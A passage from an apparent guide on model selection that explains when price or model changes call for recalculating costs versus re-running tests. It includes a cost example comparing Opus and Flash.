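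Some changes only require the user to recalculate costs, without running a model again. When a provider changes a price, ends a discount or revises its charges for cached text, a user who has saved the token counts from the last test can use them to calculate the new costs. The user can also recalculate if the cost of an error changes, for example because employees stop checking the answers.

Other changes require a new test on real problems:

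- A provider releases a model that costs no more than the current choice, or one that may be accurate enough to justify a higher price.
- The provider updates the model behind an existing name or changes its default reasoning effort.
- The work becomes harder or longer, or the actual bill per problem drifts away from the measured cost.
- A spot check finds more errors than the test predicted.

If none of these happens, testing every three months is reasonable given how fast models are changing in 2026. For someone with a few hundred problems a month, testing may cost more than a better choice would save. In the SELF-POT example, a user with 300 problems a month who loses $1 per error saves about $39 a month by choosing Opus over Flash, enough to pay for perhaps an hour of an employee's time.
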